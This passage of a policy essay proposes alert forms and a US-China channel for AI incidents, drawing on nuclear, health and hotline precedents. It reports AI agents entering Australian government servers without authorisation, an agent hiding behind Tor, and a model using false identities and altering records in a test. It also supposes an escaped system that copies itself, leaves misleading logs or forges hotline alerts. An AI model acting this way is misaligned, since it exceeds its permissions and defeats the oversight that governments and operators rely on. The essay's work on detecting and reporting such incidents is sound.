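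The number of victims also grew. OpenAI's agents had been active on the sites of four Australian agencies in June, and the company notified the agencies on three different dates, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). It told Services Australia and Victoria's health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement. By early October OpenAI had given notice of a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

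A numbering system would have helped someone in Canberra to see these as parts of one incident. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the body receiving an initial report assign it a number, which the sender repeats in every follow-up and the final report. They also propose that senders mark answers such as dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. This takes little effort, improves on free text, and makes a correction look like a normal part of the process rather than an embarrassment.

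### Severity in a single number

A minister who receives an alert wants to know how severe the incident is. Nuclear officials rate severity on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Events with no safety significance get a 0.

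Assessors look at the harm to people and the environment, the damage to the barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of defence failed. Under the last criterion, an event that hurt nobody can score up to 3 if almost nothing was left to prevent an accident.

The INES scale performed badly at Fukushima in 2011. Japanese regulators rated the accident 4 on 12 March, 5 on 18 March and 7 on 12 April, by which time the largest releases were over. The final rating matched Chernobyl's, although the regulators estimated that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactivity. The geophysicist David Smythe argued that year that INES was a public relations tool more than a scientific measure, because its levels are loosely defined and nothing can score above 7. Countries also rate their own accidents, which gives them a reason to choose a low rating at first. The IAEA has always presented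 the scale as a way to inform the public and does not want it used as the basis for an emergency response.

An AI alert could still use a number if the sender marks it as provisional. I would split it in two, for practical reasons already seen with INES.

 

One rating would cover the harm so far, and the other would cover how few safeguards remain to prevent something worse. An escaped model that has hurt nobody would score low on the first and high on the second, whereas INES would give it at most a 3. The Medicare breach would also score low for harm, but it looks much worse on safeguards because the model lacked the protections of OpenAI's public products, the portal's refusals did not stop it, and nobody noticed for weeks.

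### Forms made for later analysis

The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is the obvious candidate for a standard AI form. Seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, which would be about the right number for an alert, but the OECD designed the form to compare incidents across countries and sectors.

According to the comparison of reporting forms by Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's form covers the rights attached to a system's use, its autonomy and whether several systems interacted. Reporters also sort causes into categories such as overreliance, human error and intentional misuse, and specify whether the incident affected groups such as children, businesses or trade unions. Someone studying 500 incidents needs these categories to find patterns, but an official whose water utility is under attack doesn't, and the sender probably couldn't fill them in on the first night.

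The European Commission's draft form comes closer to an alert. It opens with simple questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to the final report. Sidhu and colleagues' own template also accepts uncertain answers, but contact details are optional, and it has a field for the incident's end date but none for whether the system is still running. In an emergency, knowing whom to contact and whether the system is still running matters more than almost any other information.

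A public database entry is even less of a warning. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707, with a date, a one-paragraph summary and six linked reports.

### A form for AI alerts

An alert form for AI could borrow the timing of the nuclear convention and the certainty labels of Sidhu and colleagues. Every alert would start with the same seven items:

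- **Time:** when the event started, when someone noticed it, and whether it is still going on
- **Place:** the affected organisations and systems, and the countries they are in
- **System:** the AI model and its developer, if known
- **Effect:** what has happened so far, and what could plausibly follow
- **Confidence:** how sure the sender is of each item, and what nobody has checked yet
- **Containment:** what the sender or developer has done, and what is still open
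- **Contact:** a person who can answer questions at any hour, and the time of the next update

The sender would then add whichever of two further parts applies.

| If a person seems to be responsible | If the AI system seems to be acting on its own |
|---|---|
| **Method:** how the attacker uses the AI system, in outline | **Model and access:** what the system can do, and which tools, accounts and networks it can reach |
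| **Accounts:** the accounts and payment details involved, and whether the developer has closed them | **Where it runs:** the developer's computers, a rented server or somewhere unknown |
| **Targets:** who the attacker has gone after, and who may be next | **Copying:** whether it can copy itself, and whether it has |
| **Signs to search for:** traces that a potential victim could find in its own logs | **What has stopped it so far:** measures that worked, and measures that it got round |

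The sender should fill in both columns if the cause is unclear. When an agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the victim could have completed most of the left-hand column within days, but none of the right. OpenAI could later have supplied the rest. If the form made the sender choose a cause first, a wrong guess would hide half the questions.

The confidence item is especially important for the right-hand column. If alignment is easy, a developer's statement that its model has stopped is probably reliable. But a system that hides what it does could leave misleading logs, so the sender should say whether the evidence comes from records the system could have altered.

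Fixed fields also make translation quicker, which is one reason the American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchange formatted messages.

OpenAI has accepted that misuse and autonomous behaviour need a joint approach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it offered to help Australia develop ways to disclose AI cyber behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional". Its taskforce is due to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year, according to Stanciuc.

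### A specimen alert

Suppose OpenAI had told the US government about the Medicare breach on 12 August, and an American contact point had alerted its Australian counterpart the next day. OpenAI disclosed the facts below in September, and this example assumes it already knew them in August. The American contact point, the entry on copying and the deadlines are invented.

**ILLUSTRATION ONLY. No government sent this message.**

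**Initial alert, 13 August 2026. AI agent entered an Australian government server.**

| Field | Entry | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 18:00 to 19:00 UTC on 18 June. OpenAI recorded it by 12 August | Known |
| Place | Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, Services Australia | Known |
| System | Experimental OpenAI model for internal use, without the full safeguards of public products | Known |
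| Effect | The agent ran instructions on the server without an account or password. It read program files and settings, and created a test file | Known |
| Data taken | No sign yet of patient records or passwords, but the review is unfinished. Treat passwords on the server as unsafe | Unknown |
| Containment | The agent's run has ended | Known |
| | The flaw is probably still open to anyone who finds it | Estimated |
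| Person responsible | No sign that anyone told the agent to break in | Estimated |
| Signs to search for | Unusual requests to the public reporting interface at the time above, and an unexplained test file | Known |
| Model and access | The agent could reach the open internet | Known |
| Where it runs | Computers under OpenAI's control. No sign of continuing access to the server | Estimated |
| Copying | Nothing suggests that the agent copied itself | Unknown |
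| What stopped it | Nothing. The run ended before anyone noticed the break-in | Known |
| Please do now | Take the reporting interface offline, keep the server's logs and confirm receipt by telephone | |
| Sharing | Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate only, until the flaw is closed | |
| Contact | Duty officer, at any hour. Next update by 15 August | |

With this message, Services Australia could have closed the portal and changed its passwords four weeks before OpenAI's email arrived. A later update would have moved "passwords" from unknown to known and added the other agencies under the same reference number.

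The specimen isn't much longer than the email OpenAI sent. Bot Mutiny reported that the email had most of the technical facts, including the affected statistics page. It also ended with "Best", which prompted TechRadar's headline *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The tone probably did less harm than what the email left out. An alert needs a heading that can't be mistaken for a routine tip, a request for specific action and a deadline for the next message.

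### What a warning can give away

The sample alert leaves out the exact requests the agent sent to the server. Anyone who had them could have repeated the attack, and the alert would have passed through several offices before reaching someone who could fix the flaw.

Details in an alert can do harm, most often when the alert is about misuse. A description of how a criminal got a model to write malware can serve as instructions for the next criminal. If the sender learned of the attack by intercepting the attacker's communications, a detailed warning may show the attacker which channel to abandon. The receiving government may also exploit a software flaw described in the alert, since most large countries use flaws for spying as well as repairing them. Since 2021 Chinese law has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and researchers at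 the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that the ministry shares them with China's main civilian intelligence service. American agencies have their own procedure for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for spying.

In a loss-of-control event, the sensitive information is mostly about the developer. To explain how an agent escaped, the sender may have to reveal that a company has an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills, where that model runs and which safeguards failed. A rival government could use the description of the failed safeguards to plan a theft of the weights, or treat the model's abilities as a reason to speed up its own programme. Yet the recipient needs much of the same information to judge whether its own networks are vulnerable to the escaped system.

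A software fix closed the flaw in the Medicare portal. Nobody can promise an equivalent fix for a model that deceives its operators, so the details of how it deceived them may stay dangerous to reveal for much longer.

### The usual remedies and their costs

Cybersecurity teams often mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show who may see a message. The current version, which the incident-response association FIRST published in 2022, has five labels.

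| Label | Who may see the message | Effect if it had been on the Medicare alert |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The Australian duty officer could not tell the agency that runs the server |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | The same problem, unless the contact point sat inside that agency |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | The agency could act, if it counts as a client |
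| GREEN | The wider professional community, but not the public | Other agencies could check for the same flaw, and the news might leak |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Everyone could check, including attackers |

People follow the colour labels because they want to keep receiving messages. The labels are not legally binding, and a government that wants to exploit a flaw will ignore them. They also suit organisations better than governments, where the contact point and the affected agency are usually separate. The specimen alert therefore names the two bodies that may see it, which is clearer than using a colour.

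A sender can also give **indicators without methods**, which are traces such as internet addresses, file names or account names that a recipient can look for without learning how the attack worked. This protects the method well, but the recipient can find only attackers who reuse the same traces. AI agents may do so less often, since they can try a different approach on each target. Internet addresses would have been nearly useless against the British test agent that hid behind Tor. The recipient also can't tell from a list of addresses whether its own systems have the same weakness.

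Intelligence services sometimes pass on a conclusion without explaining how they reached it, so the recipient has to take the warning on trust. It can't tell whether warnings from two allies rest on the same intercepted call, and a cautious minister may refuse to act on such a warning by shutting down a hospital network. A label stating how certain the sender is helps a little, if the sender has been right before.

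Security researchers normally wait until a flaw is fixed before they publish it, and commonly give the manufacturer 90 days. In the meantime, other users of the product stay exposed without knowing it. This practice doesn't justify OpenAI's delay, because researchers who withhold a flaw from the public still tell the people who can fix it.

For most incidents, splitting the message is probably the best compromise. The contact point gets the short alert, and the technical team that has to act gets the method separately, in encrypted form. The sender then has to trust a few engineers rather than a whole government. Splitting takes time, because the two sides must agree on encryption and named recipients beforehand. Contact details also need some protection. The IAEA does not make its emergency contacts public, so that the lines stay free for emergencies.

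### The dispute over cryptography

None of these remedies works well for the weaknesses that AI systems have recently found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, software updates and private messages. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about their findings, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-making, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

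The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She reasoned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

If she is right, other governments have a strong claim to a warning, because their banks and ministries often rely on the same algorithms. But it is hard to write a warning that is both safe and useful. If nobody has used the weakness yet, there are no indicators of an attack to share. Naming the affected algorithm would by itself tell a rival's mathematicians, and their AI systems, where to look. Waiting for a fix before sending the warning could take years, since organisations replace cryptography slowly, and a spy who has stored old messages can decrypt them later.

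The sender could instead recommend a replacement and a deadline without giving reasons. IBM and the NSA did something similar in the 1970s, when they designed part of DES, an American encryption standard, to resist an attack that they kept secret. Outsiders suspected a back door for years. Academic researchers rediscovered the attack around 1990, and it became clear that the design had made DES stronger against it.

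A foreign government that got such advice from Washington today would have the same doubt and less time to resolve it. It would risk either spending heavily to replace sound cryptography or continuing to use an algorithm the sender already knows how to break.

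## The direct line between governments

A short, accurate alert does no good if it reaches an office that has closed for the night. Governments have run direct lines for emergencies since 1963. When these lines have failed, it has usually been because the person who received a message did not pass it on or nobody on the other side was willing to talk, and seldom because of the equipment.

### The Washington–Moscow hotline

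During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, slow communications delayed negotiations between American and Soviet leaders. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its messages to a telegraph runner. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled that the staff could only pray the runner would do the job promptly, according to Lawfare, an online journal of national security law. One of Nikita Khrushchev's longer letters took Washington nearly 12 hours to receive and decode.

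The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It began as a set of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films, because a written message leaves a record and gives the reader time to think. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, so neither leader depended on a translator who worked for the other. The operators encrypted messages with tapes of random characters, each used only once. Each country made the tapes for its own messages, and its embassy delivered them in the other's capital.

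Crews tested the link every hour, day and night, so that they would discover a break in the cable within the hour instead of during the next crisis. The Americans sent test messages such as passages from Shakespeare and encyclopaedia entries. The cable did break at least once, when a Finnish farmer ploughed it up.

The line's first serious use came in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled learning that morning that the line ended in the Pentagon, and having to get it extended to the White House. Hourly tests over nearly four years had checked the cable but not the connection to the president. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American planes heading towards the fighting were going to investigate the attack.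 Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

An AI channel would need to carry the same sort of message. A government that discovers an American or Chinese AI agent inside its power grid will want to know whether somebody sent it, and the other government may be the only one that can answer.

### Routine messages

The hotline was for leaders in an emergency. In 1987 the two countries agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that handle routine messages about weapons. Sara Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes them as an open, secure link that works around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) suggests that the centers' message format could be useful for AI, because agreeing on short standard messages would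 force both governments to think through their technical and organisational arrangements.

Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the centres exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or about six a day. Many were routine, such as a notice that a bomber had moved to another base. The duty officers on each side knew the forms and that the equipment worked, and they were used to getting messages from the other government.

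Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, most of the notifications stopped, and the treaty expired in February 2026. But Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Both countries benefit directly from these notices because neither wants a test launch to be mistaken for an attack.

The centres' founding agreement also lets either side send messages that no treaty requires, as a gesture of goodwill. An AI channel could include a similar clause for sharing an ambiguous log file that doesn't meet any notification threshold.

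In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia received the message, but it is much harder to show that the warning had any effect.

### When the message stops at the front desk

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, it looked like a missile fired from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, as planned.

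Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier. The Russian government received the notice but failed to get it to the radar crews, who had only minutes to judge what they were seeing. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to firing anything.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale at Services Australia in September, when its staff had OpenAI's email but the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An AI contact point would need an up-to-date list of the people to wake for each kind of target, such as a hospital, a bank or a military network.

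The health regulations address this problem through national focal points. Each country must name an office that the World Health Organization can reach at all times, and confirm its contact details every year. The office also passes messages to other ministries and collects information from them. Nearly every country therefore has a working contact for health emergencies, which is not the case for AI. But approval rules slow many focal points down, and a review after the COVID-19 pandemic found that many lacked the authority to do their job. The amended regulations now also require each country to name a national authority to coordinate the work across government.

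The duty officer at an AI contact point should probably be able to send a first alert without approval, and need approval only for the details. Ministers will dislike this because a low-ranking official could embarrass the government with a false alarm. Keeping the first message private and allowing alerts to be cancelled would limit the embarrassment.

### Calls that nobody took

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take their calls, although a presidential hotline between the two capitals had existed since 1998.

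The American and Chinese defence ministries got their own direct line in 2008. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China refused. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Both calls would have connected. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises an explanation for the silence from Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days or longer.

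That is a serious problem for a line meant to carry unconfirmed news within hours. It may be less serious than it looks, because an alert only has to be received, unlike a call about a balloon, which requires a conversation. China can also notify other countries when it decides to. In September 2024, it gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. But that launch was planned, so officials had time to agree on the message, whereas an AI agent's escape would be unplanned.

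A first alert should require as little as possible from the recipient. A duty officer could confirm receipt without commenting on the content, and both governments could agree in advance that confirming receipt is not an admission of anything.

### How the US–China AI channel came about

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led for China. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The two governments also seem to have wanted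 different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the United States was more interested in specific risks.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US president in January 2025. Asia Society mainly blames how the American side staffed it. A line that depends on particular advisers will end when they leave, which is one reason to put it in a permanent office that is already staffed at night.

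President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to restart AI talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson discussed the plan at a briefing on 19 May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents multiplied. Xiao (2026) argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition.

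Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the talks for the United States. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

#### The proposal of 20 September

Bessent proposed mutual alerts about national security events to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject China most wanted to reopen. The exclusion probably helped, because it stopped either side from trading warnings for chips. The Americans also planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites. The Chinese account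 of the meeting listed AI among the topics but did not address the American proposal.

#### Two statements about one agreement

Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week. The White House published a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, Washington time, and China's list of outcomes followed on 26 September. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording.

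| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

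"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list uses only "AI".

The difference in wording may be cosmetic, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was not one. An official who did not want to send an alert could argue that an ordinary coding agent cannot cause an "SI incident". One sentence in the operating rules defining both terms to cover any AI system would prevent this.

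China's account of the leaders' conversation was more specific than either text. Lonergan quotes one line about jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI" and another in which AI "must be kept under human control". Together they cover misuse and loss of control, but they describe what the leaders discussed and are not part of the sentence that sets up the channel.

The Chinese list also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It is unclear which line the officials would use if an AI agent entered a military supply network.

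#### November

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions, since the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

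*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) paraphrases Bessent as describing an alert as one government telling the other about a serious incident involving "its" models. If the channel follows that wording, the duty to warn falls on the country whose developer built the model. This suits loss of control, because the developer has the logs, but it suits misuse less well. If Chinese police found a gang using an American model against banks in several countries, China would have the evidence, but the wording would not clearly cover a Chinese alert because the model is American.

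Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer communication to keep AI under human control and guard against its security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

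The most concrete AI news came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

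The Shenzhen meeting does not appear to have settled anything about the incident line. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange on AI that both governments promised for November, or whether the leaders' conversation counted as that exchange. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year.

### What the governments have not said

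By early December, neither government seemed to have published any rules for the channel, or said whether it was open.

| Missing detail | What officials have said | How other systems settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Bessent led the American side of the talks. Nobody has named an office to run the line | The 1987 agreement set up a national centre in each capital |
| Threshold | "Serious" incidents, after the earlier American proposal of national security events | The health regulations list diseases and ask four questions |
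| Response time | Swift notification, without a number of hours | Countries have 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization once they have assessed an event |
| Follow-up | Nothing specific | The nuclear convention requires updates and prompt answers to questions |

Who staffs the line matters most, because the right people could improvise the rest. The American proposal came out of talks between economic officials, who had little to do with hacked servers or escaped models. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department has a formal role on AI, while the cyber regulator and the police receive incident reports. In Washington, several bodies share responsibility, including the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon. If each government picks the office that negotiated the line, an alert may reach someone who doesn't know whom to call.

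*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, argues for a dedicated line because existing ones fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. It recommends having technically capable people on both ends. The line would be used for both misuse and loss of control, since the paper's examples are a malfunctioning autonomous system, model weights stolen by criminals or other groups outside government, and a compromised AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries.

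Lonergan, writing in the online journal War on the Rocks, thinks it is wrong to judge the channel as arms control, because it would not slow AI development in either country and has no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan sees it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals a little more transparent to each other. By that standard the missing details are not a fatal flaw, because the two sides can add them later. But the line has no operator, so it does not yet count as a confidence-building measure either.

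### Would an alert look like an attack?

Christopher LaRoche objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond. A technical failure could therefore be mistaken for an attack even with the channel in place. EconoTimes summarised LaRoche's objection on 17 November.

The 1963 agreement had no criteria either. It provided for a link "for use in time of emergency" and left the leaders to judge what counted as one. That worked because very few events could have led to nuclear war, and a president would recognise one. AI incidents are far more numerous, and the first person to see one is an engineer or duty officer who notices something strange. LaRoche's objection is therefore stronger for AI than it would have been for the hotline.

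Lonergan adds that China looks at AI's security risks partly in terms of the security of the government and the Communist Party. Chinese officials might consider a flood of AI-written political material a serious incident and expect a warning about it, while American officials would mostly regard the same material as lawful speech. A list of criteria would have to deal with this difference.

The two governments could open the line before settling this, starting with the events both already fear and testing their judgment on the rest. Each side could take the public facts of ten incidents, including the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, decide separately whether to send an alert, and then compare answers. Researchers ran this kind of exercise with health officials and found where they disagreed. It would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, an American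 think tank, suggested starting with similarly modest exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold up even these.

Al-Sayed describes how dangerous a misreading could be. AI agents could escape a careless laboratory and break into a rival country's critical infrastructure. Military command systems sometimes share networks with civilian ones, so the rival government might believe its command systems were under attack and not wait for the technical analysis. The American nuclear policy of 2022 left room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

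### The companies have the information

Al-Sayed's main criticism is that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers suit a world in which governments own the weapons. When the Soviet Union reported a missile launch, its own military had carried out the launch and knew the details. But private companies build the most advanced AI models. The US government regulates these companies lightly, has few independent means of testing their models, and learned about some of the recent break-ins only because the companies reported themselves. On this view, a direct line between governments is pointless without domestic regulation.

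This is right about the order of events. No direct line between governments, however well equipped, could have carried news of the Medicare breach in August if OpenAI had told no government about it.

A direct line between governments can still be useful, even if they aren't the first to see most AI incidents. Health ministries don't own the hospitals and laboratories that first see most outbreaks, yet they run a useful warning system with the information they get. Governments could also use the line to make requests. If Chinese investigators found an American model in a hacked network, they could ask Washington about it, and American officials would have a reason to call the developer that night. And governments are the first to find some evidence, particularly of misuse by spies and criminals.

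Al-Sayed's second worry is harder to answer. When one government apologises to another, the company that caused the problem can escape attention. A private alert between governments may spare a developer the public anger that OpenAI faced in Australia, and so remove some of the pressure to improve. Naming the developer in every alert helps the government that receives it, but does less for the public, who may never see the alert.

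### A habit of talking

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) said in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing needed to talk regularly. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published the paper a few hours before the White House announced the channel.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchanged messages daily on familiar forms. The US–China defence line had neither daily traffic nor familiar forms, and it went unused when the Americans needed it. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends a standing dialogue based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. It concludes that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

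China called off the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in 2024. An AI channel would face the same pressure, so its emergency messages should not depend on regular meetings continuing.

Familiarity also doesn't give a duty officer permission to speak. If Freeman is right about the Chinese hierarchy, hourly test messages would keep the equipment working but would not remove the main obstacle. Drills would have to include the people who approve messages. For example, the two sides could rehearse an alert about a fictional AI agent in a port's computer system at an awkward hour, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can disconnect the port. It would also be worth practising a false alarm, so that both sides have withdrawn one before a real case.

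### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

Two proposals published in September came from participants in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne described what two participants recommended shortly before the Washington summit.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell that this had happened.

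Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed banning AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or that attacks nuclear command systems, and protecting energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the phrase to mean quite different degrees of machine independence. That request looks even more relevant after Shenzhen, where the leaders apparently agreed that humans must be "involved" without saying what that means.

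Jiang's third idea is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country's system might treat the response as an attack. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is the most valuable because it lets a government call before it knows what happened. A government could also falsely claim that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, and the hotline would give the other government no way to check.

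A hotline would do little about the speed that worries Jiang. If two automated systems attack each other within seconds, people will start talking only after the exchange is over. They could still use the line to stop another exchange, but limits on what the systems may do on their own have to come first. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### The Chinese ship

An incident in the spring of 2026 looks like the sort of misunderstanding these proposals are meant to prevent. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN broke the story on 18 September, and *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) covered it for The Intercept, an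 American news site.

Biddle's title overstates the facts. Preparing to stop a ship is several steps short of war, and the account rests on CNN's reporting. But boarding a Chinese vessel because of a false report would have been a grave incident between two nuclear powers.

In the terms used here, the incident was close to an accident. Nobody meant the model to mislead, and it wasn't pursuing any goal of its own. The error passed through an analyst and then officers who acted on the report, so human involvement alone did not stop it.

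A notification channel would probably not have caught the mistake. The Americans could not warn China of something they had not noticed, and China did not know that its ship had become a target. A direct line might have helped if someone in Washington had been willing to ask Beijing about the cargo, though few officers would warn a suspected smuggler's government before a raid. The line would have been most useful after the raid, if the boarding party had found nothing.

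### A line that an AI system could read or forge

The older hotlines had to keep working when farmers accidentally cut their cables, and be secure against spies. A hotline for AI incidents may have to carry a warning about an AI system that is already inside one of the governments' networks.

Suppose an agent has copied itself to two servers, and officials report that they have found one of them. If the agent can read the message, it learns which copy they haven't found. If it can write messages, it could send a false alert to persuade a government to shut down its own power controllers, or a false all-clear to persuade it to stop looking. Delaying a message by a day might do as much harm. A hostile government or a criminal using an AI system could try the same things, and would be more likely than the agent to have a reason to.

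No public evidence suggests that an AI system has tampered with a government line. But Mythos 5 showed some of the skills this would take when it used false identities and altered records in the British test, though only on a public website.

Better encryption solves only part of the problem, because most secure links rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and AI systems have recently found unexpected weaknesses in cryptography. The random tapes of 1963 do not have this vulnerability. If the characters are truly random, secret and never reused, no amount of computing power can recover the message. Similar one-time keys can also show that nobody has altered the message. Couriers have to deliver the keys, which is inconvenient for long files but easy for a one-page alert.

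An intruder on the computer where an officer types the alert can read it before it is encrypted. This is the main argument for separate, simple equipment that has no connection to the internet or office networks and can do little except send and receive short forms. It should have no AI assistant for drafting or translation. The two sides could instead agree on translations of the fields and common answers in advance and keep them on paper.

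Officials also need a way to confirm each other's identity. A familiar voice on the telephone is no longer good evidence, because software can clone it. After a serious alert, the recipient could call back by a different route and ask for a code word that the two offices exchanged in person at their last meeting.

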